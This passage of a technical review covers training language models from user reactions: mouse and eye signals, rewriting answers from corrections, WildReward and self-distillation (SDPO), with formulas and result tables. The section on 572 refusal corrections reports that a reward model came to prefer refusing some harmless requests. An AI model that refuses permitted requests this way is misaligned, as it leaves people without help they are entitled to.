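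Personal feedback is still useful for adapting answers to one person. Jin and colleagues put it into a persona, so that a model can learn that a particular user likes formal emails without writing formally to everyone.

### Mouse movements and eye tracking

Most users never comment on an answer, but they may show what they think of it by what they do with it. Search engines have long learned from clicks. Chat assistants give people less to click on, so researchers have looked for other signals, such as whether a user copies an answer or keeps an edit the model suggested.

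Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested two of these signals in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They paid crowdworkers to learn about Wikipedia topics by asking language models at least three questions per topic. In about half of the 1,336 tasks, workers saw two models' answers side by side and said which they preferred. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where on the screen the worker was looking. Chang and colleagues kept 59 of the 83 workers after discarding those with poor recordings or careless summaries.

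Chang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict which of the two answers a worker would prefer. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, probably because both answers were usually good and workers knew little about the topic. Adding features of the workers' mouse and eye movements, such as how far into each answer a worker had read, raised accuracy to 64%. They trained eight language models with DPO on the predicted preferences. Predictions that used mouse and eye movements improved answer quality nearly three times as much as predictions from the text alone.

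Mouse data, which any website can record, was more useful than eye-tracking data from the webcam. This seems to be because workers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll through a long answer, so the mouse roughly followed their eyes. With short answers they could leave the mouse anywhere, and the eye-tracking data became more important.

The improvement is probably real but somewhat overstated, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all of their data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. Even at 64% accuracy, the model is wrong about more than a third of the choices, so its predictions could help only when many are combined.

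It is also uncertain how well the method would work in an ordinary chat. When two answers are side by side, mouse movements can show which one a person spends more time on, but an assistant normally gives only one. Chang and colleagues collected some data of this kind by asking workers whether they preferred the current answer or the previous one. The mouse and eye data helped there too, but the two answers were to different questions. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, while someone at home might leave an answer open and do something else.

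Reading habits varied widely, even among these paid workers. Some read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the answer at all. A long pause could mean that a person is interested, confused or typing the next question. The text of a follow-up can often show which it was, so mouse data would be most useful alongside the labels from the conversation.

Such data also raises a new question of consent. The workers had agreed to be recorded, and browsers ask for permission before a website can use the camera. But websites can record mouse activity without a permission request, so users who are careful about what they type could reveal their preferences without knowing it.

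## Rewriting answers from users' corrections

The most direct way to learn from a correction is to produce the answer the user wanted and train the model to prefer it. A developer takes a conversation history *x*, the model's answer *y* and the user's follow-up *o* from the log, then asks a language model to rewrite *y* to meet the objection in *o*. The rewrite and the original answer form a preference pair for *x*. The developer leaves *o* out of the training prompt, so the model has to learn to give the better answer without first being corrected.

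In the email conversation, the user replied to the long, chatty draft with "more formal, and leave out the budget". The rewriting model turns that draft into a formal one that omits the budget. The two drafts then form a preference pair for the original request, with the formal draft as the better answer. Training with DPO makes the formal draft more probable and the chatty one less probable.

The second draft in the log satisfied the user, but it may open with "Here is a more formal version", which would make no sense in a first answer. Developers therefore tell the rewriting model not to mention the feedback. Jin and colleagues also tell it not to make the answer much longer unless the user asks, and to follow safety guidelines whatever the user wants.

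The model could still learn the wrong lesson from the pair. It may learn to write formally to everyone, or to write short emails, since the formal draft is probably shorter too.

Measuring whether the corrections help is also difficult, because a good rewriting model improves many things the user never mentioned, and the model in training learns from those improvements too. To find out what the correction added, researchers need a control in which the same rewriting model answers the same request without seeing the correction.

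### WildFeedback

Shi and colleagues used this approach on WildChat to build WildFeedback, a collection of 20,281 preference pairs. After finding the follow-ups in which users sounded dissatisfied, they made each pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o read the conversation and summarised the user's preferences in complete sentences, for example that the user prefers concise and direct answers.
2. The conversation up to the disputed answer became the prompt, and the disputed answer became the worse half of the pair.
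3. GPT-4o wrote a new answer to that prompt, with the summary as its instructions. This became the better half.

For the email, the summary might be that the user prefers a formal tone and doesn't want to mention the budget. GPT-4o would then write a new email instead of editing the first draft.

Some users want explicit or harmful content, so Shi and colleagues added "The response should be safe" to the instructions. They also used OpenAI's moderation tool to remove some conversations. They acknowledge that these precautions are not foolproof.

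Shi and colleagues made further versions of the data for three small open models, Phi 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. Each model wrote both answers in its own pairs, one with the summary and one without it. This makes the data on-policy, but the user never saw the answer marked as worse and might have had no complaint about it. The small models were also bad at following the summaries. In a sample of 500 pairs, only about half of the answers they wrote with the summary suited the user's preferences better, compared with over 70% of GPT-4o's. Shi and colleagues discarded the pairs that failed, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 for each model.

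They then trained each model on the better answers alone, and afterward used DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts from existing instruction datasets. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts and chose the better one, without any user feedback. This table gives win rates in percent for the models trained on GPT-4o's answers. In both tests, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general requests and corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, and Arena-Hard has 500 difficult technical requests.

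| Model and test | Before training | WildFeedback | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3, AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Phi 3, Arena-Hard | 15.4 | 32.4 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3, Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 32.9 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 2, AlpacaEval 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2, Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.9 | 27.6 |

Training on WildFeedback improved every model, but training on UltraFeedback, which contains no user complaints, produced most of the same gains. WildFeedback's advantage was larger when Qwen 2 wrote its own answers. The model then scored 42.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with WildFeedback and 38.3 with UltraFeedback, and 36.1 and 29.2 on Arena-Hard.

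Shi and colleagues also tested the models on requests from WildChat users whose conversations were not in the training data. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8%. It won 50.8% when the judge received a checklist of what the user wanted.

These results don't show that the corrections caused the advantage, because the two collections also have different prompts. WildFeedback's prompts include earlier turns of real conversations and average 929 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 159 for UltraFeedback. Shi and colleagues had no control in which GPT-4o answered the same WildChat prompts without the summaries.

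### Rewrites with a persona

Jin and colleagues did include such a control. Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), has two variants. In the first, "user-guided rewrites", the model revises its earlier answer using the user's follow-up. The revised and original answers form the pair.

Training examples include the user's persona along with the conversation, so that one person's taste doesn't become everyone's default. A language model writes the persona from the user's past messages, listing up to five points about how the user likes the assistant to respond, such as "prefers a formal tone at work".

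Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were going to train. This brings the data closer to on-policy, but a user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer may not apply to Llama's. The experiment may therefore understate how much a correction helps when the user is responding to the model's own answer.

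The training uses a version of DPO that takes the persona into account. For each pair, let

*R*⁺ = π_θ(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*) / π_ref(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*)

*R*⁻ = π_θ(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*) / π_ref(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*)

Training then minimises

*L* = −E[log σ(β(log *R*⁺ − log *R*⁻))]

The terms are:

- *x* is the conversation up to the request, and *p* is the user's persona.
- *y*⁺ is the rewrite, and *y*⁻ is the original answer.
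- π_θ(*y* | *x*, *p*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to this conversation and persona. π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model.
- *R*⁺ is therefore how many times more probable the rewrite has become since training began, and *R*⁻ is the same ratio for the original.
- β sets how much these changes count.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. Applied to a difference between two scores, it gives the Bradley-Terry formula, so the result is the model's implied probability that the rewrite is better.
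- E is the average over all pairs. The logarithm and the minus sign make the loss *L* small when the implied probabilities are close to 1. (Jin and colleagues' printed formula lacks the minus sign, but minimising it that way would favour the worse answers.)

Without *p*, this is ordinary DPO. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the implied probability is 50%. If β is 0.1 and training makes the rewrite a thousand times more probable and the original a thousand times less probable, the logarithms of the ratios differ by 13.8. Multiplying this by β gives 1.38, which σ converts to a probability of 80%. In a 200-token answer, a thousandfold increase requires each token to become only about 3.5% more probable on average.

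### Rewards that depend on the user

Many requests have no useful follow-up to guide a rewrite. For these, the second variant of RLHI, "user-based rewards", has the model write 64 answers to the same request. An existing reward model scores them given the user's persona, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. The model keeps writing new answers as it learns, so the data stay on-policy.

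If the email's author later asks for a letter to a client and doesn't mention tone, the persona should make a formal letter more likely to be chosen. However, the user never reacts to any of the 64 answers. Past conversations affect the choice only through a few lines of persona, and otherwise it depends on the reward model's general standard for a good answer.

### How much of the gain comes from users

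Jin and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each. They held back each user's last five conversations and had the models answer the messages in them. OpenAI's o3 model acted as an LLM judge. It inferred the user's preferences from the earlier conversations, then decided whether this user would like the new answer better than ChatGPT's original one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, with and without a persona in its prompt during the test:

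| Training | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| none (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| new answers written from scratch | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| user-guided rewrites | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| rewards that ignore the user | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| user-based rewards | 51.3 | 52.5 |

The full method raised the win rate from 32.5% to 54.9%. Most of this gain also appeared in the control in the second row, where the model wrote new answers without seeing the original answer or the user's correction and the win rate still reached 46.3%. In the test without personas, the corrections added 5.7 points of the total 19.5-point gain.

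This smaller gain does look like the method's intended effect. A model that has learned what people usually have to ask for should improve most on the first message of a conversation, before the user has corrected anything. On first messages, the model trained on corrections won 57.0% of comparisons and the control won 47.2%. On later messages, the gap was only 4 points.

Ten people also compared answers on 50 messages each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained Llama in 72.6% of cases, and preferred the model trained on user-based rewards to the untrained Llama in 74.0%. This is good evidence that training improved the answers. It doesn't show that users' corrections were responsible, because the participants didn't compare either model with its control. The participants also had to judge the answers on behalf of users they didn't know.

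The benefit of knowing the user almost disappears when the test involves no particular user. On AlpacaEval 2, the score was 77.9 with user-based rewards and 77.0 with rewards that ignored the user. It was 35.2 with the rewrites and 34.7 with answers written from scratch. The differences on Arena-Hard were about as small. Personalisation is unlikely to help much on such tests, but corrections of factual errors and missing steps should help if the model learns anything general from them.

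### Filtering the rewrites

Most of the raw material was of little use. Without quality filtering, Jin and colleagues found that user-guided rewrites improved the score on the user-based test by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points with filtering. On the standard tests, the gains were 3.3 and 17.7 points. (Their tables imply somewhat different gains with filtering, but the contrast is far too large for that to matter.)

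The filter first discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original, which protects against harmful or confused requests. It also drops pairs whose original answer is short or scores very badly, and pairs whose rewrite scores more than one point higher than the original. Jin and colleagues treat these as signs of an unclear prompt. The rules are sensible for removing junk, but they also remove the largest improvements and probably many everyday emails. They also let the reward model's scores override the user's preferences, so if a user wants something that scores poorly, such as a very brief answer, the rewrite may never reach the training data.

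Simulated experiments show that bad training examples can do a lot of damage. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night on the day's shopping tasks. When a first attempt failed and the simulated user seemed to accept a second one, the two became a preference pair. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts among the training examples correlated at −0.81 with the final results. One system for reading users' reactions misclassified polite thanks as approval, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more robust.

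### Corrections in mathematics

RLHI also improved reasoning. After training on corrected maths solutions, Llama's average accuracy on four maths and science tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. No public log had enough real conversations about difficult maths, so Jin and colleagues simulated the users. They took 10,000 wrong solutions from a dataset in which people had checked every step, and generated comments about them such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error."

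The simulated users never gave the right answer, which makes the gain more impressive. But they always knew where the first mistake was, and a student who asks for help with a proof often can't find it. Jin and colleagues also report no control for this experiment in which the model tried again without being told where it had gone wrong. The result suggests that accurate comments are useful, but the experiment doesn't measure how often real users provide them.

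### Complaints that users keep to themselves

A rewrite can address only what the user wrote, and users often leave their dissatisfaction out of their messages. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 recruited participants to write notes, hidden from the assistants, on why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. The notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages from the same conversations revealed only 450.

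Private notes can also show that an apparent complaint isn't one. One participant replied to an answer by mentioning that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 predicted that the participant was dissatisfied, but their note was appreciative. A program that rewrote this answer would have produced a version useful to someone without a microwave, but it would have wrongly treated the original as a failure.

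Jin, Li and colleagues used rewrites to make three sets of pairs and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 24.6% before training to 41.8% with rewrites based on WildChat users' messages, 44.0% with those based on their own participants' messages, and 47.9% with those based on the private notes. The notes are probably better guides than the messages, but they also yielded more than twice as many complaints. Without a control written from scratch, the experiment can't show how much of the first 17 points of improvement came from users' feedback. Asking people to write down their reactions may also make them more critical than they would be at home.

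### Liu and colleagues' case against corrections

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether the content of a complaint improves a new answer. They took 1,000 answers that users had complained about from each of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two replacements for each. For one, it read the request, the original answer and the complaint. For the other, it read only the request. A reward model compared the two replacements, once with the complaint in view and once without it. The table shows how often the replacement based on the complaint won:

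| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| reward model saw the complaint | 48% | 44% |
| reward model saw only the request | 19% | 9% |

The bottom row partly underrates the replacements based on users' complaints, because the reward model was given only the request, which doesn't show what the user left unsaid. But even when the reward model was also given the complaint, these replacements did slightly worse than the fresh ones.

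One possible reason is that the corrected version starts from a weak draft. The original answers came from older models, mostly Vicuna-13B in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A model that revises such an answer may keep its structure and some of its faults, while a model that writes a new one can use its full ability.

Liu and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. They tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the table gives averages over five training runs:

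| Model and log | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench but worsened them in all four on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before training. Choosing requests that users had complained about didn't help on WildBench either, since fresh answers to randomly chosen requests gave equal or better results.

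Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are detailed enough that a model has little to guess about what the user wants. A model trained to add what earlier users had wanted may then follow the instructions less closely. In the email example, a model that has learned to leave out budgets would do badly on a request that asks for one.

Liu and colleagues' training method may also have made the corrections look worse. They trained the model only on the replacements, without the rejected answers, while Jin and colleagues found that training on pairs worked better for both variants of RLHI. Liu and colleagues also didn't separate general complaints from personal ones or apply a filter like the one that made such a difference in RLHI. Their results are strong evidence against using raw corrections this way, but weaker evidence against using carefully chosen ones.

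### Don-Yehiya and colleagues' reply

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that corrections do help and that the usual way of judging answers hides the benefit. They took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations, after removing those that seemed personal. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each disputed answer twice, once with the feedback and once without. Both revisions started from the same original answer, so a weak draft could not put only one of them at a disadvantage.

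An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the feedback and decided whether each revision had dealt with it. In a separate test, the same model chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last row covers only the cases in which the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the one without had not:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| problem fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
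| problem fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| judge preferred the only revision that fixed the problem | 34% | 54% |

If these figures are right, an LLM judge often rejects improvements that users asked for. Similarly, when Shi and colleagues checked WildFeedback's pairs, GPT-4o often chose the answer written without the user's preferences until they gave it those preferences.

A weakness of the figures for fixed problems is that the user's feedback defines success. A model that has read "mention the deadline" will mention the deadline more often than one that hasn't. The judge also had to check whether the revision introduced new errors, but it had no independent description of a good answer. If a user's correction replaces a true statement with a false one, a revision that adopts the false statement could count as a fix.

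The judge's decisions about real conversations were also unreliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared them with human decisions on 63 revisions and found a kappa of only 0.24. At that kappa, if the judge and the human each called 70% of revisions fixed, they would disagree about nearly one in three.

If the judge's mistakes were random, they would tend to shrink the difference between the two kinds of revision, so the true benefit could be larger than it appears. But the mistakes may favor revisions written with the feedback, which can repeat the user's words without solving the problem. A judge checking for those words may accept them. The 34% and 54% cover only cases where the judge marked one revision as a success and the other as a failure, so they depend on the same doubtful decisions and don't measure how often the judge was wrong.

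### Planted errors

A second experiment avoids much of this difficulty. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests and had another model plant a small error in each, such as a reversed comparison or a missing step. They did this once for each of four kinds of error, which gave 2,000 damaged answers. The feedback described the planted error, so it was known to be accurate, and the judge's decisions about fixes agreed well with human ones (kappa 0.81).

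Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 49.2% to 80.8% for Qwen3-8B. More informative feedback helped more. On a smaller sample, Qwen3-8B fixed 59.5% of errors when told only that the answer was wrong, and 65.9% when the feedback identified the problem without giving the solution. This is good evidence that a model uses the content of a correction and doesn't just benefit from a second attempt.

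The LLM judge also failed on this cleaner data. In the 205 cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when given feedback, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time. For Qwen3-8B's revisions, it did so in 80.9% of 574 cases, probably because errors that a small model struggles with are easier for a strong judge to detect.

When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the judge compare the original answer with the damaged one, which was otherwise almost identical, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. The judge can evidently detect these errors, but overlooks them when the answers also differ in style. The revisions written without feedback changed tone and layout more, and the judge seems to have favored those changes.

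This part of the reply is convincing. LLM judges can miss a real correction, so a poor score from a judge doesn't prove that the correction was useless. But the model that planted the errors also wrote the feedback, with exact information about what was wrong, whereas real users are often vague and sometimes mistaken.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models. They expect their findings to hold in training, but a correction that fixes one answer may not improve the model. For example, a correction saying that one program needs a particular software library may not help the model write the next program. The bias they found may explain some of the losses in Liu and colleagues' experiment, since an LLM judge also scored WildBench. However, an LLM judge scored MT-Bench too, and there the corrections mostly helped.

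Corrections clearly help a model repair the answer that the user complained about. Training on the repaired answers probably also helps a model suit particular users. But there is little evidence so far that this training improves answers for everyone more than training on fresh answers from the same rewriting model would.

### An experiment that could decide

To settle the question, researchers would have to change only what the rewriting model knows. For each disputed answer, the same model would write four replacements, using:

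1. the request alone
2. the request and the original answer, with an instruction to improve it
3. the same material, plus a statement that the user was dissatisfied
4. the same material, plus the user's actual correction

Researchers would pair each replacement with the original answer and use the same method to train four copies of one model, each on its own set of pairs. They would train each copy several times to average out chance differences. If a filter rejected any of the replacements for a request, they would drop that request from all four training sets, because otherwise one copy could end up with easier requests than another.

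New users would then bring their own requests and choose between the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. This avoids both weaknesses in the earlier evidence, because success wouldn't depend on the old corrections or an LLM judge. For code and maths, a program could also check the answers. If the fourth model beat the third, the content of the corrections would be worth having. If all four did equally well, the users' main contribution would have been their requests.

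*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) has already compared specific feedback with a bare instruction to try again on a narrow task, translating English sentences into formal specifications of how a system should behave over time. Accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points higher with specific feedback. But the models were revising their own translations, not learning from them for later tasks, and the feedback didn't come from chat users.

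The experiment should also include a separate test with the users who wrote the corrections, using their later requests and a persona for each user. An average over new users would hide any benefit that a personal correction has for the person who wrote it.

A test of whether corrections improve a model would need to be large. If they raised the share of comparisons the model wins from 50% to 52%, researchers would need about 5,000 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A company with a popular assistant could collect that many in a day, but doing so would be a major project for a university.

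## Learning from reactions without preference pairs

Rewriting methods need a second answer for every complaint, but two methods from early 2026 use only the logged answer. WildReward, by Peng and colleagues, turns each user reaction into a grade and trains a reward model to predict it. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), by Kleine Buening and colleagues, instead measures how the user's next message changes the model's own probabilities for the words of its answer.

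### Predicting the grade

WildReward is trained on 186,000 answers from WildChat. Each answer comes with the preceding conversation and a grade for the user's reaction, from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). The data exclude neutral reactions. The grades are ordered, but nobody knows whether the step from a correction to friendly interest is as large as the step from interest to thanks.

Ordinal regression is a way to learn from ordered categories without assuming equal steps. The model estimates three probabilities: that the grade *g* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimises

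*L* = −Σ [*I*ₖ log P(*g* > *k*) + (1 − *I*ₖ) log(1 − P(*g* > *k*))]

The sum runs over *k* = 1, 2 and 3, and *I*ₖ is 1 if the actual grade is above *k* and 0 if it isn't. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each true statement and a low one to each false statement. The score of a new answer is

*R* = 1 + P(*g* > 1) + P(*g* > 2) + P(*g* > 3)

If the model's probabilities for the long, chatty email draft are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The user's correction counts as a 2, which gives a loss of 1.13. Friendly interest, a 3, would have given a loss of 0.72, and an outright rejection would have given 3.32.

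*R* is the average grade implied by the model's probabilities, so it weights the steps equally even though the training doesn't. It can also hide disagreement among users. Three probabilities of 0.53 give about 2.6 too, but they mean nearly half of users would reject the answer and the rest would love it.

Grades have a clear advantage over pairs because they should make scores comparable across prompts. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so an answer that scores 5 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 3 on another. Comparable scores from WildReward would let a developer search a whole log for poor answers with a single cut-off. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 held-out WildChat answers, and WildReward was better than conventional reward models at ranking the answers users liked above those they disliked.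 However, the test labels came from the same log and the same kind of automatic labelling as WildReward's training data, which gave it an advantage.

An answer also gets a grade only if the user reacts to it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a signal such as copying an answer as depending on both whether the user liked the answer and whether they acted on that opinion. WildReward does not correct for users who stay silent, such as those who look elsewhere instead of complaining.

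### Results on reward model tests

Peng and colleagues trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared them with eight reward models trained on preference pairs. In most of these tests, the reward model has to pick the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Test | WildReward (8B) | INF-ORM (70B) | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
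| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 54.0 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.2 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | 70.2 |

The most informative result is how much scores drop from the easy part of RM-Bench to the hard part. The correct answer is longer and more polished than the wrong one in the easy part, and this is reversed in the hard part. INF-ORM drops 38 points, while WildReward drops only 14. Peng and colleagues explain WildReward's smaller drop by noting that people usually complain when a long answer is wrong.

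This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. WildReward started from Qwen3, a 2025 model, while the eight models it was compared with date from 2024 and mostly started from older models. Peng and colleagues cite the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 but didn't test against it, and they didn't train Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs as a control. The resistance to polish may also come partly from the labelling model, which could use the quality of the answer to label unclear reactions.

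WildReward's confidence, measured by the gap between its scores for two responses, is a good guide to its accuracy. When Peng and colleagues kept only pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of the pairs in the normal part of RM-Bench remained, and WildReward ranked 87% of them correctly. A developer could accept WildReward's rankings of such pairs and send the rest to people or a stronger model.

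### 572 complaints about refusals

Users sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request. A reward model that learns from these complaints will learn that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such cases, and it found 572, or 0.3% of the data, which they corrected. They also tried leaving out the positive examples they had mined from neutral messages. The table shows how the 4-billion-parameter version did on the safety questions in the normal part of RM-Bench, in percent:

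| Training data | Prefers refusing a harmful request | Prefers answering a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| without the 572 corrections | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| without the mined positive examples | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| without either | 39.7 | 95.5 |

Guessing would give 50%, so without the corrections the reward model usually scored a harmful answer above a refusal. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to comply with harmful requests. But the complete version preferred a refusal for 28% of harmless requests, compared with 3% without the corrections. People have good reason to complain when an innocent question is refused, and the corrected reward model seems to have learned to favour refusals too broadly.

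Removing the corrections changed accuracy on chat, maths and code by at most one point. A developer who looked only at those scores would miss that 572 examples had determined how the reward model treats refusals.

### From scores to a better assistant

A reward model can score answers that no user has seen, including answers to new prompts. Peng and colleagues used WildReward, which was trained without preference pairs, to create pairs for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Llama wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts from an existing instruction collection, WildReward scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a pair.

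The average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, with the largest gains on AlpacaEval 2 (33.1 to 41.3) and Arena-Hard (55.7 to 63.5). The same procedure with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, reached an average of 60.4. When Llama wrote four answers to each prompt before training began, rather than during training, the average rose only to 58.6. Peng and colleagues suggest that such answers no longer match what the model writes as it learns.

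### Learning from hindsight

A chat model can usually write a better email after reading "more formal, and leave out the budget". SDPO uses this ability to train the model to write that way before the user complains, without generating the better email during training.

Let *x* be the conversation up to the request, *y* the model's answer and *o* the follow-up. Take the token at position *i* of the answer, *yᵢ*, and call the part of the answer before it *sᵢ*. The model computes the probability of that token twice, once normally and once with the follow-up in its prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the logarithm of the ratio the token's advantage:

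*Aᵢ* = log [π_θ(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *sᵢ*) / π_θ(*yᵢ* | *x*, *sᵢ*)]

Suppose the chatty draft opens with "Hey". The model gave "Hey" a probability of 0.30 when it wrote the draft, but gives it only 0.06 when the request for a more formal email is added to its context. The advantage is log(0.06 / 0.30), or about −1.61, so training makes "Hey" less likely. If the probability of "Thursday" rises from 0.50 to 0.60, its advantage is +0.18, and training makes it slightly more likely. SDPO therefore scores each token separately, whereas a reward model gives the whole draft a single score.

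The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The model answers *x* with *y*, and the system stores the probability of each token.
2. The user sends the follow-up *o*. If the conversation ends instead, there is nothing to learn from this answer.
3. The system adds *o* to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. The same model then computes new probabilities for the tokens of *y*.
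4. The system calculates each token's advantage.
5. A training step lowers −Σ *Aᵢ* log π_θ(*yᵢ* | *x*, *sᵢ*), treating the advantages as fixed numbers. This raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

On average, these steps have the same effect as minimising

*L* = Σ KL(π_θ(· | *x*, *sᵢ*) ‖ π̄_θ(· | *x*, *o*, *sᵢ*))

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The bar means training holds the second set fixed during each step. Distillation usually means training a model to match the probabilities of a stronger one. Here the stronger model is the same model with more information, hence the name self-distillation.

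Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the advantages for 24 conversations. When a user asked for an email in a formal, professional tone, words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" had strongly negative advantages. When the next message was an unrelated arithmetic problem, the advantages were close to zero throughout. SDPO can therefore ignore a change of subject without a separate program to label it, although 24 chosen examples can't show how reliably it does so.

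### The form of the feedback

How precisely SDPO assigns blame depends on what the follow-up contains. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, using as extra information either a complete correct solution or a critique that repeated the model's correct steps word for word and changed only the wrong ones. On 30 test problems, 35.8% of the model's answers were correct after training with critiques, compared with 30.6% after training with complete solutions.

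The complete solution was worded differently from the model's own, so even correct steps received negative advantages. A user who replies "leave out the budget" gives SDPO a clear target, but one who pastes in an entirely different email could similarly make almost every word of the draft look wrong. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes a related failure in models that carry out tasks over several steps. Showing the model a complete successful attempt could make it perform worse than before training, because it learned to copy the example instead of making the right decision at each step.

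Kara and Ersoy also found that stating that a step was correct, without repeating the step, tended to produce negative advantages on it. SDPO may therefore learn much less from praise than from corrections, because its prompt contains the user's reaction but not the answer being praised. For example, "Thanks, that's perfect" doesn't show whether the email began with "Dear" or "Hey".

### Does SDPO maximise what the user wants?

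Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that SDPO maximises the user's hidden reward, *r*, meaning how much the user really values an answer. It needs two assumptions, which they describe as idealised:

- Users choose their next message partly by how rewarding it is: p(*o* | *x*, *y*) = p(*o* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*)) / *Z*(*x*, *y*), where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.
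- The model uses the follow-up as evidence about the answer, exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes: π_θ(*y* | *x*, *o*) is proportional to π_θ(*y* | *x*) p(*o* | *x*, *y*).

Combining the two and averaging over the messages the user might send gives the advantage of the whole answer, *r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*).

However, *Z* also depends on the answer. Suppose a good answer is worth 5 to the user and a poor one is worth 1, whatever the user writes next. Then log *Z* is also 5 for the good answer and 1 for the poor one, so both advantages are zero and SDPO does not favour the good answer. The argument therefore needs a third assumption, that log *Z* is about the same for all answers.

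The second assumption also conflicts with how SDPO works. By Bayes' rule, "leave out the budget" is evidence that the draft mentioned the budget, so the model should raise the probability of a draft that mentions it. SDPO lowers that probability because it prompts the model to act on the message. The case for SDPO therefore has to rest on experiments.

Experiments with a related version of SDPO, which learns from error messages and correct solutions instead of users' replies, also cast doubt on the theory. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this version's training steps with the direction that would most increase reward on new problems. On Qwen3 models, the steps matched that direction less closely than those of ordinary reinforcement learning did, and they often pointed away from it.

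### What SDPO improved

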